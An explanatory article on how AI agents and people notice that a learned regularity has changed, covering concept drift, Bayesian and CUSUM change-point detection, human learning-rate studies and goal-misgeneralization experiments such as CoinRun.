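# How AI agents notice, or fail to notice, that a learned pattern no longer holds

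## What it means for a learned pattern to break

An AI agent that works in the same environment for long enough learns what results its actions have and comes to rely on them. If the environment then changes without warning, the agent has to discover from its own experience that something it relied on is no longer true. Researchers study this problem under several names, including concept drift, novelty adaptation and open-world learning. One of the simplest examples comes from the board game Monopoly.

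A Monopoly player who passes the Go square normally collects $200. Mayank Kejriwal, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues altered a digital version of the game so that the player pays a wealth tax there instead. Almost everything a good player knows stays true: the rents, the colour groups, the aim of bankrupting everyone else. But each lap of the board now costs money, and it costs more than the tax alone, because the old payment is gone as well. Spending nearly everything on property just before Go used to be reasonable, with income a few squares away. Now the player has to arrive there with cash in hand, and so has to buy more slowly. Kejriwal, writing in The Conversation, expected a human player to work this out and thought that an AI player bent on acquiring property might not find the right balance until too late. (The fall in wins mentioned there,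 from 80% of games to 25%, is a hypothetical illustration and not a result.)

Kejriwal and Thomas demonstrated the simulator behind the altered game in 2020 and describe it in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). An agent plays a long series of games, for instance 40. The first nine follow the ordinary rules, and the rest contain the change. The team that built the agent doesn't know what will change or when, and the agent has to notice the change during play, without stopping to retrain.

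### Agents, environments and regularities

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything else. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts even the agent's body, its sensors and the effects of its actions as parts of the environment. At each step the agent observes something of the environment's state and acts, then receives a reward and a new observation. Its *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Textbooks write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s (McGill University course material, 2022).

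A *regularity* is a relation that an agent has learned to rely on, such as "passing Go brings money". The agent need not store it as a statement. A Monopoly program may contain nothing like a belief about Go, only a habit of spending freely that works as long as the money keeps coming. A *rule change* is an unannounced change in how the environment responds while the goal stays the same. The *change point* is the moment the old regularity stops holding. The definition of a rule change holds the goal fixed because pursuing an outdated goal is a different problem from pursuing the right goal by outdated means.

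Some changes have no sharp change point. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abrupt changes, which happen in a single step, from gradual ones, in which the old and new rules coexist for a while, and incremental ones, in which the rule shifts slightly at every step. Old rules can also return, as seasonal patterns do, and an agent that erased what it knew has to learn it again.

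Many recent agents run on a *language model*, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text, and that can also write computer commands this way. The model's *context* is the text it uses to produce its next output, including its own earlier actions and their results. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a task, so it can get information about a rule change only from the context.

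### New inputs, new rules, and changes that only some strategies meet

An *out-of-distribution input* is one that the agent's training would rarely or never have produced. It does not imply that any rule has changed. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector that is trained only on pictures from sunny days and then has to work in snow. The detector may well fail, even though the definition of a car has not changed. The solution is to extend the old rule to unfamiliar material rather than drop it, which would make things worse.

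In the opposite case, the scene stays familiar but a rule changes. In a small grid world that Balloch and colleagues built, a yellow key opens the door between the agent and its goal, and the agent learns to fetch that key. From a certain episode on, the yellow key stops working and a blue one opens the door. Both keys may have been in the room from the start, so the agent may see nothing different until it tries the lock.

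Some changes matter only to an agent that works in a particular way. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. In one of its examples, a folder becomes read-only. An agent that saves its output in that folder finds that its method no longer works. Another agent doing the same task on the same machine never encounters the change because it saves its output elsewhere.

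You can't reliably tell which of these cases has come up from how striking a change looks. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that if Monopoly's two dark blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, both turn lime green, a colour new to the board, play can go on exactly as before. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, fewer squares have changed, but the game is different. A player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them, and Boardwalk is now the only property of its colour, so its owner can start building at once.

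The same holds for changes in physics. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a near-optimal agent that could not adapt, using CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Over a reasonable range, changing the strength of gravity made no difference to the agent's performance, even though it kept predicting the pole's motion with the wrong value. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, and a stronger force hurt it more, because the force directly affects the agent's only decision, which way to push.

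Researchers disagree about whether to define novelty by the agent or by the environment. Singh and colleagues define it relative to an agent's strategy, as the read-only folder example suggests. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines it by the environment alone, on the ground that two agents with different histories could otherwise never face the "same" novelty, and nobody could compare them. A tester can use both definitions. Defining the change by the environment lets every agent receive the same one. The tester then has to check whether the change breaks anything each agent relies on, because an agent that still performs well after a rule change may have adapted, or it may never have depended on the old rule.

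### Why a changed rule is hard to see in familiar inputs

Some notation makes the difficulty exact. Let x be the input and y the outcome that goes with it, so that for a lender x is a loan application and y is whether the borrower repays. The probability of seeing a particular pair splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The factor P(x) describes which inputs turn up, and P(y | x) describes what follows from them. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, define *virtual drift* as a change in P(x) alone and *real drift* as a change in P(y | x) alone; in *mixture drift* both change. The snow pictures are virtual drift. The yellow key is, near enough, real drift. (Usage varies from author to author, and "concept drift" can mean real drift only or all of these.)

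Suppose a monitor uses only the inputs, x. If P(x) is the same before and after the rule breaks, then any statistic the monitor computes has the same distribution before and after, so the monitor raises the alarm no more often than it did while the rule held. More data or a better statistic does not help. Adding the system's predictions or confidence does not help either, because a fixed model computes those from x too.

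*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on 1.37 million loans covering 11 years. Four monitors tracked the applicants' data, the model's scores, and the uncertainty and confidence of its predictions. When Solozobov changed the relation between applications and outcomes but left the applications untouched, none of the four measurements changed at all in any time window. This was guaranteed, because the monitors don't use outcomes, so the result illustrates the argument without adding to it. In lending, such a change can go undetected for a long time, since the outcome of a consumer loan may take 12 to 36 months to arrive. In practice, the inputs often shift along with the rule, and that shift can happen to reveal the rule change.

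An agent that acts is better placed than a lender to notice a change, because the result of each action usually appears in its next observation. If the yellow key no longer opens the door, the room looks the same as before until the agent tries the key and the door stays shut. But the agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes. Balloch and colleagues describe a door that once needed a key and is now unlocked. An agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key forever, since doing so still works. An agent may also be unable to observe parts of the environment directly. The CartPole agent observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, so it can learn about gravity only from how those four values change.

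### From evidence to a new strategy

Between a rule change and a recovery lie four steps, and an agent can get stuck at any of them. Singh and colleagues define them strictly enough that a judge reading the record of a run can mark where each one happens:

1. The agent meets the evidence. Something it observes reflects the change specifically; a generic error message that could mean anything does not count.
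2. It recognises that something is off, by treating the observation as unexpected or as inconsistent with what it had assumed. It need not know why.
3. It diagnoses which assumption failed, well enough to explain the trouble and guide a response. Restating the symptom is not a diagnosis.
4. It revises its strategy, and the new method gets past the obstacle while still doing the original task. An attempt that fails does not count, and neither does a cheat.

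In one of their tasks, the agent has to start a server that keeps running in the background. The usual way is to put "nohup" in front of the launch command, but the experimenters had set up a script that intercepted nohup and refused to run it. Two runs of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, met the same error message, "Operation not permitted". In one run, the agent read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle, started the server without it and confirmed that the server responded. That run passed all three of the task's tests. In the other, the agent did not work out the cause, tried further launch commands that still contained nohup, and failed all three tests.

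The evidence that a pattern has broken is not always an error message. In another task, the experimenters stored log files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search for the word "ERROR" reported a count of zero. Zero is a plausible result for such a search, so an agent has to find it suspicious before it can start diagnosing the problem.

An agent can also make a good revision without a full diagnosis. In one case, a stray invisible character in the first line of a script stopped it from launching. GPT-5.4-mini suspected that line or the file's line endings. It never looked at the character, but it got the script to run by another route. Similarly, a Monopoly agent that held more cash after a few bad laps would be safe for the moment, but without knowing that Go was the cause, it could hardly tell how much cash it needed.

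### Perseveration and false alarm

*Perseveration* means continuing to act on the old rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong. The agent's first attempt with the yellow key after the change is not perseveration, since it had no way of knowing about the change, but the tenth probably is. Perseveration can look like effort, as in the failed server run, where the agent kept trying new commands that all depended on the one thing that no longer worked. How much harm it does depends on what the old rule now leads to. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes a hypothetical Monopoly board on which half the properties cost five to ten times their old price. An agent that kept buying by its original policy would quickly go bankrupt.

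The opposite error is the *false alarm*, abandoning a regularity that still holds. Noise causes many false alarms, and so do unfamiliar inputs that an agent or its monitor mistakes for a change in the rule. Solozobov cites a study of working supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a shift in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice. False alarms attract less attention than perseveration, perhaps because the agent often still finishes the task, though more slowly and by a worse method. For example, an agent might stop using a reliable package server after one network timeout and build all its software by hand.

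The same observation can lead to either error. Kejriwal and Thomas mention a loaded die as a change that an agent might have to detect. Three sixes in a row are some evidence of loading, but a fair die gives three sixes about once in every 216 sets of three throws. An agent that always ignores such runs will have a long *detection delay*, the number of steps between the change point and its recognition of the change. An agent that replaces its strategy after every such run will keep abandoning sound ones. Reacting to less evidence shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. How much evidence to require depends a good deal on how reliable the pattern was. An action that works nine times in ten will fail about once in ten tries even if nothing has changed. But if a key has opened the door every time for a thousand episodes, a single failure leaves little doubt that something has changed.

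## How much contrary evidence should end reliance on a pattern

After one failure, an agent can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to calculate how likely it is that the pattern has changed. It needs to know how often patterns of this kind change and how much more probable the failure is if the pattern has changed than if it hasn't. Whether the agent should then stop relying on the pattern also depends on how harmful it would be to drop a pattern that still holds, or to keep one that doesn't.

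### From a failure to a probability

The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds of a change after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The *hazard rate* is the probability that the rule changes at any given step. It sets the odds of a change before any evidence, so a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 999. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is if the rule has changed than if it has not.

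Suppose an action has succeeded 98 times out of 98 and then fails. The agent can't know the true failure rate under the old rule, which might be zero or a couple of percent. A common estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 in 100. Suppose the action would fail 70% of the time under a changed rule. The failure is then 0.70 / 0.01 = 70 times as probable under the changed rule as under the old one. Multiplying the prior odds of a change, 1/999, by 70 gives odds of 0.07, or a probability of about 6.5% that the rule has changed, so even after a perfect record, one failure is much more likely to be bad luck.

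A second failure in a row raises the probability of a change to 71%. The old rule's estimated failure rate has risen to 2 in 101, so this failure has a likelihood ratio of about 35, which raises the odds of a change from 0.07 to 2.5.

An action that normally works 90% of the time needs more failures than that. If the action again fails 70% of the time under the new rule, each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. One failure puts the probability of a change at 0.7%, two at 5%, three at 26% and four at 71%. Each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.9, so it cuts the odds of a change to a third of their previous value.

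These figures assume that the change, if there was one, came just before the first failure. It could have come earlier and stayed hidden, because the new rule still lets 30% of attempts succeed. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the full calculation, which has two stages at every step. With p for the current probability of a change, ρ for the hazard rate and L for the likelihood ratio of the new observation:

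p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

The first line accounts for the chance that the rule has broken since the last observation, and the second applies the evidence. For the action with 98 successes, the full calculation puts the probability that the rule has broken at about 9% after one failure and 78% after two, so the shortcut slightly underestimated it.

The first line also keeps the probability of a change above zero, however long the successes continue. If an agent starts out certain that the rule can't change, its hazard rate and its odds of a change are both zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise those odds.

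### What the two errors cost

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a change. If the probability of a change is p, leaving costs (1 − p)F on average and staying costs pM. Leaving is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed change and a false alarm are equally harmful, the agent should stop relying on the pattern once a change is more likely than not. If a missed change is 20 times as harmful, the agent should stop once the probability of a change exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. One failure after 98 successes puts that probability at 6.5%, so one failure is enough, even though the pattern probably still holds. An agent that sends payments through a service might be in this position, because each payment that goes astray is expensive, while switching to a slower service adds a delay of a few minutes.

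The formula treats the choice as final, but it usually isn't. The agent can often wait for one more outcome before deciding. Veeravalli and Banerjee analyse this version, with a fixed penalty for a false alarm and a smaller one for every step of delay. The best policy is still to leave when the probability of a change crosses a fixed threshold. The threshold is higher than when the choice is final, because staying for one more step doesn't commit the agent to staying for good. But if the agent can easily return to the old method, F is small and the threshold falls. Testing the suspect action may be better than either leaving or carrying on, if the test is harmless and takes little effort.

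Much of what people call instinct follows from this calculation. An experienced operator drops a trusted procedure after one odd result, while a novice with the same evidence repeats it three times. The two would behave this way if they held different views of how often such procedures break and how bad an unnoticed break would be. The table varies only those two estimates, keeping the record of 98 successes and the new rule that fails 70% of the time.

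| Hazard rate | Chance of a change after one failure | After two | Failures needed if both errors cost the same | Failures needed if a missed change costs 20 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 71% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 20% | 3 | 2 |

Some of the operator's advantage probably comes from perception. Someone who can tell an ordinary timeout from a strange one gets a larger likelihood ratio from the same event. The rest comes from a prior about change and a sense of the stakes, and a designer can give an agent both.

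A prior about change can come from counting past changes. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studied the point at which a language model's answer stops being faithful and starts to contain made-up material. In text that human annotators had labelled token by token (a token is a word or part of one), the hazard rate, meaning the fraction of faithful tokens that came directly before a made-up one, was 0.4%. This method requires a record of past changes, which doesn't exist for many of the regularities an agent relies on.

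### Adding up evidence without a hazard rate

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published a method in 1954 that does without a hazard rate. He designed it for factories, where an inspector has to notice that a machine has begun to turn out bad parts. The method is called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. It keeps one running total, W, and updates it after every observation:

new W = max(0, W + ln L)

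The logarithm turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Evidence for a change raises a running total and evidence against it lowers the total, which never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold.

For an action whose success rate falls from 90% to 30%, each failure adds ln 7 (about 1.95) to the running total and each success subtracts ln 3 (about 1.10). With the threshold at 6.9, four failures in a row set off the alarm. If one success interrupts them, it takes five failures. While the success rate is still 90%, the total stays near zero, because it would fall by an average of about 0.8 per step without the floor. After the rate drops to 30%, the total rises by an average of about 1.0 per step.

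Without the floor at zero, 98 successes would take the total down to −108, and the agent would need about 55 consecutive failures to get back to zero. An agent that weighs its whole history equally has this problem, and it sticks with the old rule for longer after a longer record of success. With the floor, the agent can still use a long good record to judge how reliable the old rule was, which makes each failure more informative, but those successes can't accumulate to offset later failures.

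Gary Lorden proposed comparing detectors with the same false-alarm rate by their worst-case average delay in detecting a change. He proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it achieves that minimum exactly, as Veeravalli and Banerjee recount. The proofs assume that successive outcomes are independent and that the detector has the right probabilities for both the old rule and the new one.

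### How long detection takes

The delay depends on how much evidence an average step carries once the rule has changed. The measure of this is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new rule and the old one:

D = sum over outcomes of P_new × ln(P_new / P_old)

It is the average value of ln L after the change. The approximate delay is then

delay ≈ ln(T) / D

where T is the average number of steps between false alarms while the old rule holds. The numerator is the evidence an agent must collect before it can afford to raise an alarm, and the denominator is the evidence it collects per step.

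For the fall from 90% to 30%, the divergence D = 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3) = 1.03. At one false alarm per 1,000 steps, ln T is 6.9, so the delay is about 7 steps. For a fall from 60% to 40%, D = 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln(2/3) = 0.081, and the delay is about 85 steps. The second drop is a third the size of the first, but the agent takes about 12 times as long to notice it. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) draws the same conclusion for markets, that faint changes take a long time to detect because delay is inversely proportional to the divergence.

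The approximation overestimates the delay, which matters when setting a pass mark for an agent. Calculating CUSUM's delay directly, with the threshold adjusted so that false alarms occur about once per 1,000 steps, gives between 5 and 6 steps for the large drop and between 40 and 45 for the small one. The formula in effect sets the threshold at ln T, which is more cautious than necessary. For the small drop, that threshold produces a false alarm only about once in 22,000 steps, with a delay of about 80. The ratio between easy and hard changes stays roughly the same after the correction, but an agent that needs 85 steps to detect the fall from 60% to 40% is taking about twice as long as it should.

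Because of the logarithm in the formula, cutting false alarms from one per thousand steps to one per million only doubles the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift in the average of a noisy signal and found an average delay of 6.9 steps when 12% of alarms were false. When they made false alarms more than 20,000 times rarer, the delay was 27.6 steps, four times as long. But the delay also doubles, at any threshold, if the agent's observations carry just half as much information per step. So an agent that reacts too slowly usually gains more from a better observation, such as a log file that records the cause of an error, than from a lower threshold.

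Real detectors can fall far short of the formula because they don't have the right probabilities. Itkin calculated that the best possible detector of made-up text would need about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens. A CUSUM that used simple bell curves for its 33 measurements of each token took 41 tokens. The 1.3 figure is a rough minimum because it also depends on the bell-curve model. A neural network that learned its own evidence score caught under a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 tokens on those. Counting the misses, its delay was 56 to 66 tokens. By Itkin's estimate, the learned score used less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. A detector can therefore look fast on the changes it catches while missing most of them, and the same can happen when a tester averages only over the agents that recovered.

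Independence is the other assumption that often fails. If a server goes down for a minute and an agent retries the same command five times within that minute, the five failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Multiplying five likelihood ratios would make the agent far too sure that the rule had changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes change-point detection as a way to monitor language models in service, recommends asking how probable each observation is given the ones before it. The agent in this example can simply wait before retrying, so that the next attempt provides new evidence.

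### When nobody knows the new rule

The examples so far assumed that the agent knows the action's success rate under the new rule, 30%. In practice it seldom will, and a detector built on a wrong guess can miss a real change. If the CUSUM is set to detect a fall from 90% to 30% but the success rate falls only to 70%, failures become three times as common, yet the total still drops by about 0.18 per step on average. The total therefore keeps returning to zero, and the alarm goes off only after an unlucky run of failures. This detector responds reliably only when the success rate drops below about 64%.

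Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, offer a way around this. One of their motivating cases is a robot that navigates by past sensor data in a building where someone may since have closed a door or moved the furniture. Their algorithm doesn't need a description of the new rule, only a spread of possibilities, each with a prior probability. It works with the *run length*, the number of steps since the last change, and keeps a probability for every possible run length at once. At each step it does the following:

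1. For each possible run length, it predicts the new observation from the data inside that run alone.
2. It compares the predictions with what actually happened, so that run lengths that predicted well gain probability.
3. It splits each run length's probability in two. A share equal to the hazard rate goes to "a change has just happened", which resets the run length to zero, and the remainder goes to a run one step longer.
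4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

To predict what comes next, the algorithm averages over all the run lengths. Old observations count in full while a long run explains the data well, then lose influence as fast as the evidence favors a shorter one. Adams and MacKay tried it on the daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, a period that included the OPEC oil embargo and Richard Nixon's resignation, with a hazard rate of 1 in 250 trading days. The computation grows with the length of the record, but dropping run lengths of negligible probability keeps it manageable. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn to approximate Bayesian calculations like this in simple settings.

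An agent can detect a change almost as quickly without knowing the new rule. In the earlier example of the action with 98 successes, the agent could treat every possible new success rate as equally likely instead of assuming 30%. One failure would then put the probability of a change at 4.8% instead of 6.5%, and a second would raise it to 63% instead of 71%. The agent is a little slower because it has to learn the new rule while still deciding whether there is one.

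Every version of the calculation is limited to observations that somebody chose to record and hypotheses that somebody thought to include. An agent that records only whether its commands succeed will learn nothing from a result like the false zero in the log search, because "success" is equally probable whether or not the pattern still holds, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Flagging every improbable observation doesn't help much, since improbable things happen constantly. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses, for example, is extremely unlikely. An observation counts against the old rule only if some alternative makes it more probable, and the list contains no such alternative for a change that nobody imagined. A designer can add a catch-all hypothesis that "something else is going on" and give it a small prior probability. This will detect large departures from the old pattern,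 but its predictions are too vague to detect subtle ones. Even when it becomes the most probable hypothesis, it doesn't identify what changed or what the agent should do next.

### Options the agent has stopped trying

An agent sees no outcomes from an action it doesn't take. In the terms above, the likelihood ratio for a change in that action is 1 at every step, D is zero, and the delay is infinite. The agent can therefore notice its current method getting worse but not an untried one getting better, as happened to the grid world agent that kept fetching a key for an unlocked door.

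Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, describe the general problem as a gambler's choice among several slot machines. The gambler can play the machine that has paid best so far, or try another to gather information at the risk of a worse payout. If payouts never changed, the gambler could try each machine enough times and then settle on one, but when they can change, what the gambler knows about the neglected machines goes out of date. In the recursion from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the probability of a change after n steps with no evidence coming in is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that an untried option has changed is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. The case for checking it again therefore grows with time, though most of the changes may not be improvements.

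*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines the run-length calculation with Thompson sampling, a method for choosing actions. The agent draws a random guess at each option's payoff from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. Its guesses vary more for options it is unsure about, so it sometimes tries them. When the run length has probably dropped to zero, the agent becomes unsure of the payoffs again and goes back to exploring.

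Exploration also helps an agent recover from false alarms. An agent that abandons a method that still works stops getting evidence about it, so the mistake can become permanent unless the agent retries the method from time to time. The opposite mistake, continuing to use a pattern that no longer holds, at least produces evidence of the problem because the agent's attempts keep failing.

### What people do

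Psychologists and neuroscientists have compared people with these calculations, mostly through the *learning rate*. Many models of learning update an estimate after each outcome by a fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

A high learning rate makes an agent's estimate depend mostly on recent outcomes, which is appropriate if the world changes often. If the world is stable and individual outcomes are noisy, a low rate is better because it averages over a long history.

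In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. For 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. For another 170, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half of the people did the two phases in the opposite order. People used a higher learning rate in the changeable phase. In both phases, their average learning rate was within one standard error of that of a Bayesian learner that estimated how changeable the task was from the outcomes alone. The Bayesian learner also predicted people's choices better than simpler models whose learning rates the researchers had fitted to those same choices. So people seem to estimate something like a hazard rate and adjust it within a single session.

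The simulated learner was sensibly slow to abandon a pattern. After 120 stable trials, it was confident that blue was rewarded 75% of the time. The rate then dropped to 20%. Fifteen trials later, the learner was still divided between two explanations, that nothing had changed and that blue had become a poor bet. After another 25 trials, it had concluded that blue was a poor bet, and it remained readier to expect further changes than it had been before the drop.

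Later results on whether volatility raises learning rates are mixed. In one experiment in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. But *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* (2026) found that volatility lowered the rate when people were learning how much effort to exert, and *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) calls the experimental evidence equivocal.

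One reason for the disagreement may be that people confuse change with noise. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005) distinguishes *expected uncertainty*, the known unreliability of a familiar cue, from *unexpected uncertainty*, which arises when the situation itself seems to have changed. Someone who follows the weather forecast knows that it is sometimes wrong and allows for that. If it suddenly starts being wrong much more often, perhaps because El Niño has set in, they should stop relying on it and look for other signs. In Yu and Dayan's model, the learner abandons its current assumption when its doubt about the situation exceeds u / (0.5 + u), where u is the cue's estimated error rate. This threshold is about 2% for a cue that is wrong 1% of the time and 37.5% for one that is wrong 30% of the time.

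Yu and Dayan proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with one chemical messenger, acetylcholine, and unexpected uncertainty with another, norepinephrine. They simulated their theory and checked it against other researchers' experiments. In one experiment, rats given a drug that raises norepinephrine learned faster that the useful cues in a maze had changed. Yu and Dayan point out that the same readiness to suspect a change would hurt the animals in other circumstances, which is another example of the trade-off between delay and false alarms.

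People are imperfect at telling change from noise. In Pulcu, Browning and Diaconescu (2025), *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, 70 people chose between shapes whose gains and losses varied, sometimes because the underlying averages moved and sometimes only because of noise. Participants correctly learned faster when the averages moved more. They should also have learned more slowly when there was more noise, but overall they did not, and when the averages were fairly steady, more noise made them learn faster. An ideal Bayesian observer got both adjustments right. When its estimates of noise and change were made coarser, it behaved much like the participants, who had apparently mistaken some of the noise for change. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026) shows the opposite error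 in simulation. A learner with no concept of change attributes every surprise to noise, so it learns more slowly when the world is changing faster.

People and animals also take longer to give up on an action that was rewarded only some of the time than on one that was rewarded more reliably, which psychologists call the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. *Affective–associative two-process theory* reports an explanation that fits the arithmetic here, which is that after irregular reward, it takes more unrewarded attempts to contradict what the learner expects. Suppose rewards stop altogether, with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000. If an action used to be rewarded 90% of the time, each unrewarded attempt has a likelihood ratio of 10, and three of them make a change about as likely as not. If it used to be rewarded a quarter of the time, the ratio is only 1.33, and the learner needs about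 24. Much of the apparent stubbornness is therefore reasonable, but it is harder to say how much of people's actual persistence this explains. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that researchers have tested the effect mainly in animals. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that frequent gamblers take longer to give up than recreational ones, but describes the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling as sparse. The payout rate alone would not explain the difference between the two groups if both face the same machine.

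## Why agents trained in an unchanging world miss the break

An agent can respond sensibly to contrary evidence only if it treats a change as possible. The people in these experiments had lived in a changing world long before they took part. Many artificial agents train in an environment whose rules never change, and then have to work in one where the rules do change.

### Two policies with the same score

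Reinforcement learning shifts a policy towards actions that brought more reward than expected. Suppose that a share q of the training episodes contains a rule change. The policy's average score is then

score = (1 − q) × score in unchanged episodes + q × score in changed episodes

If q is zero, the second term vanishes. With the door that opens with a yellow key, one policy always fetches the yellow key, while another tries a different key if the yellow one fails. As long as the yellow key works, both policies take the same actions and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two policies do equally well in training, which one the agent learns depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

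The watchful policy often scores lower than one that never checks, because checking uses up steps that lose points. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses mazes in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. A three-step detour to check for a change would lose 0.3 points. Suppose an episode contains a change with probability q, and checking loses c points in every episode but gains G in an episode with a change. Checking then raises the average score only when qG > c. In an unchanging world q is zero, so checking always lowers the score, and training tends to remove the habit, leaving an agent that acts as if the hazard rate were zero.

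Training also favours some patterns over others that fit equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to learn whichever pattern is easier, for instance because it uses simpler features. This can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what training rewarded.

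### The coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues' best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids monsters and scores only by touching a coin, which is worth 10 points. The training levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

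The rule was still that touching the coin earned 10 points, but the situation had changed, and running right no longer reliably brought the reward.

The training method uses an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. In 950 test images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The researchers also made the end wall passable. The actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and an agent looking for a coin would have had reason to turn back.

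The agents may have responded to the coin to some extent, since in this study they missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's reward.

One can describe the failure as a wrong goal (reach the right-hand end) or as the right goal pursued by outdated means (run right to find the coin). Both descriptions fit everything the agent did in training. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut prefers to define such failures by behaviour, because nobody can observe an agent's "true" goal directly. It is more useful for a tester to check whether the agent reacts when the expected reward doesn't come. The CoinRun agents had little information to react to, because their networks worked from the picture on the screen, with no memory of earlier steps and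 no record of past reward.

### Following a guide who is wrong

An agent that has a memory and can observe its own reward may still fail in much the same way. Shah and colleagues studied one that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that was random in each episode. The agent gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere, lost some for visiting a wrong one, and received its past reward as an input. In training it was often accompanied by an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

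The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next while its own reward became more and more negative. The agent scored far below a random policy, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The scoring rule was the same as before, but the partner had changed. Because the partner is part of the agent's environment and following it now brought a different result, this is the clearest example of a rule change among the four cases here. However, the anti-expert was there from the start of the test episode instead of taking over partway through.

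The calculation in the previous section implies that the agent should have quickly stopped trusting the expert. The expert had never led it to a wrong sphere, so if the expert was still reliable, the first penalty could only mean that the agent had strayed from the path. The agent had the evidence to doubt the expert but did not use it, probably because doubting the expert had never earned it any reward in training.

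The agent's competence made matters worse because it navigated expertly to the wrong places. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a less harmful failure.

### Easier games, lower scores

Those experiments date from 2022 and involve a handful of environments. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested the problem more broadly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on classic Atari games, by overwriting values in each game's memory as it ran. Most of the variations make the game easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in an agent's score.

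In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that agents rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. In one HackAtari variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is still just as visible, but the paddle's height no longer indicates where it is, and agents that relied on the paddle play worse.

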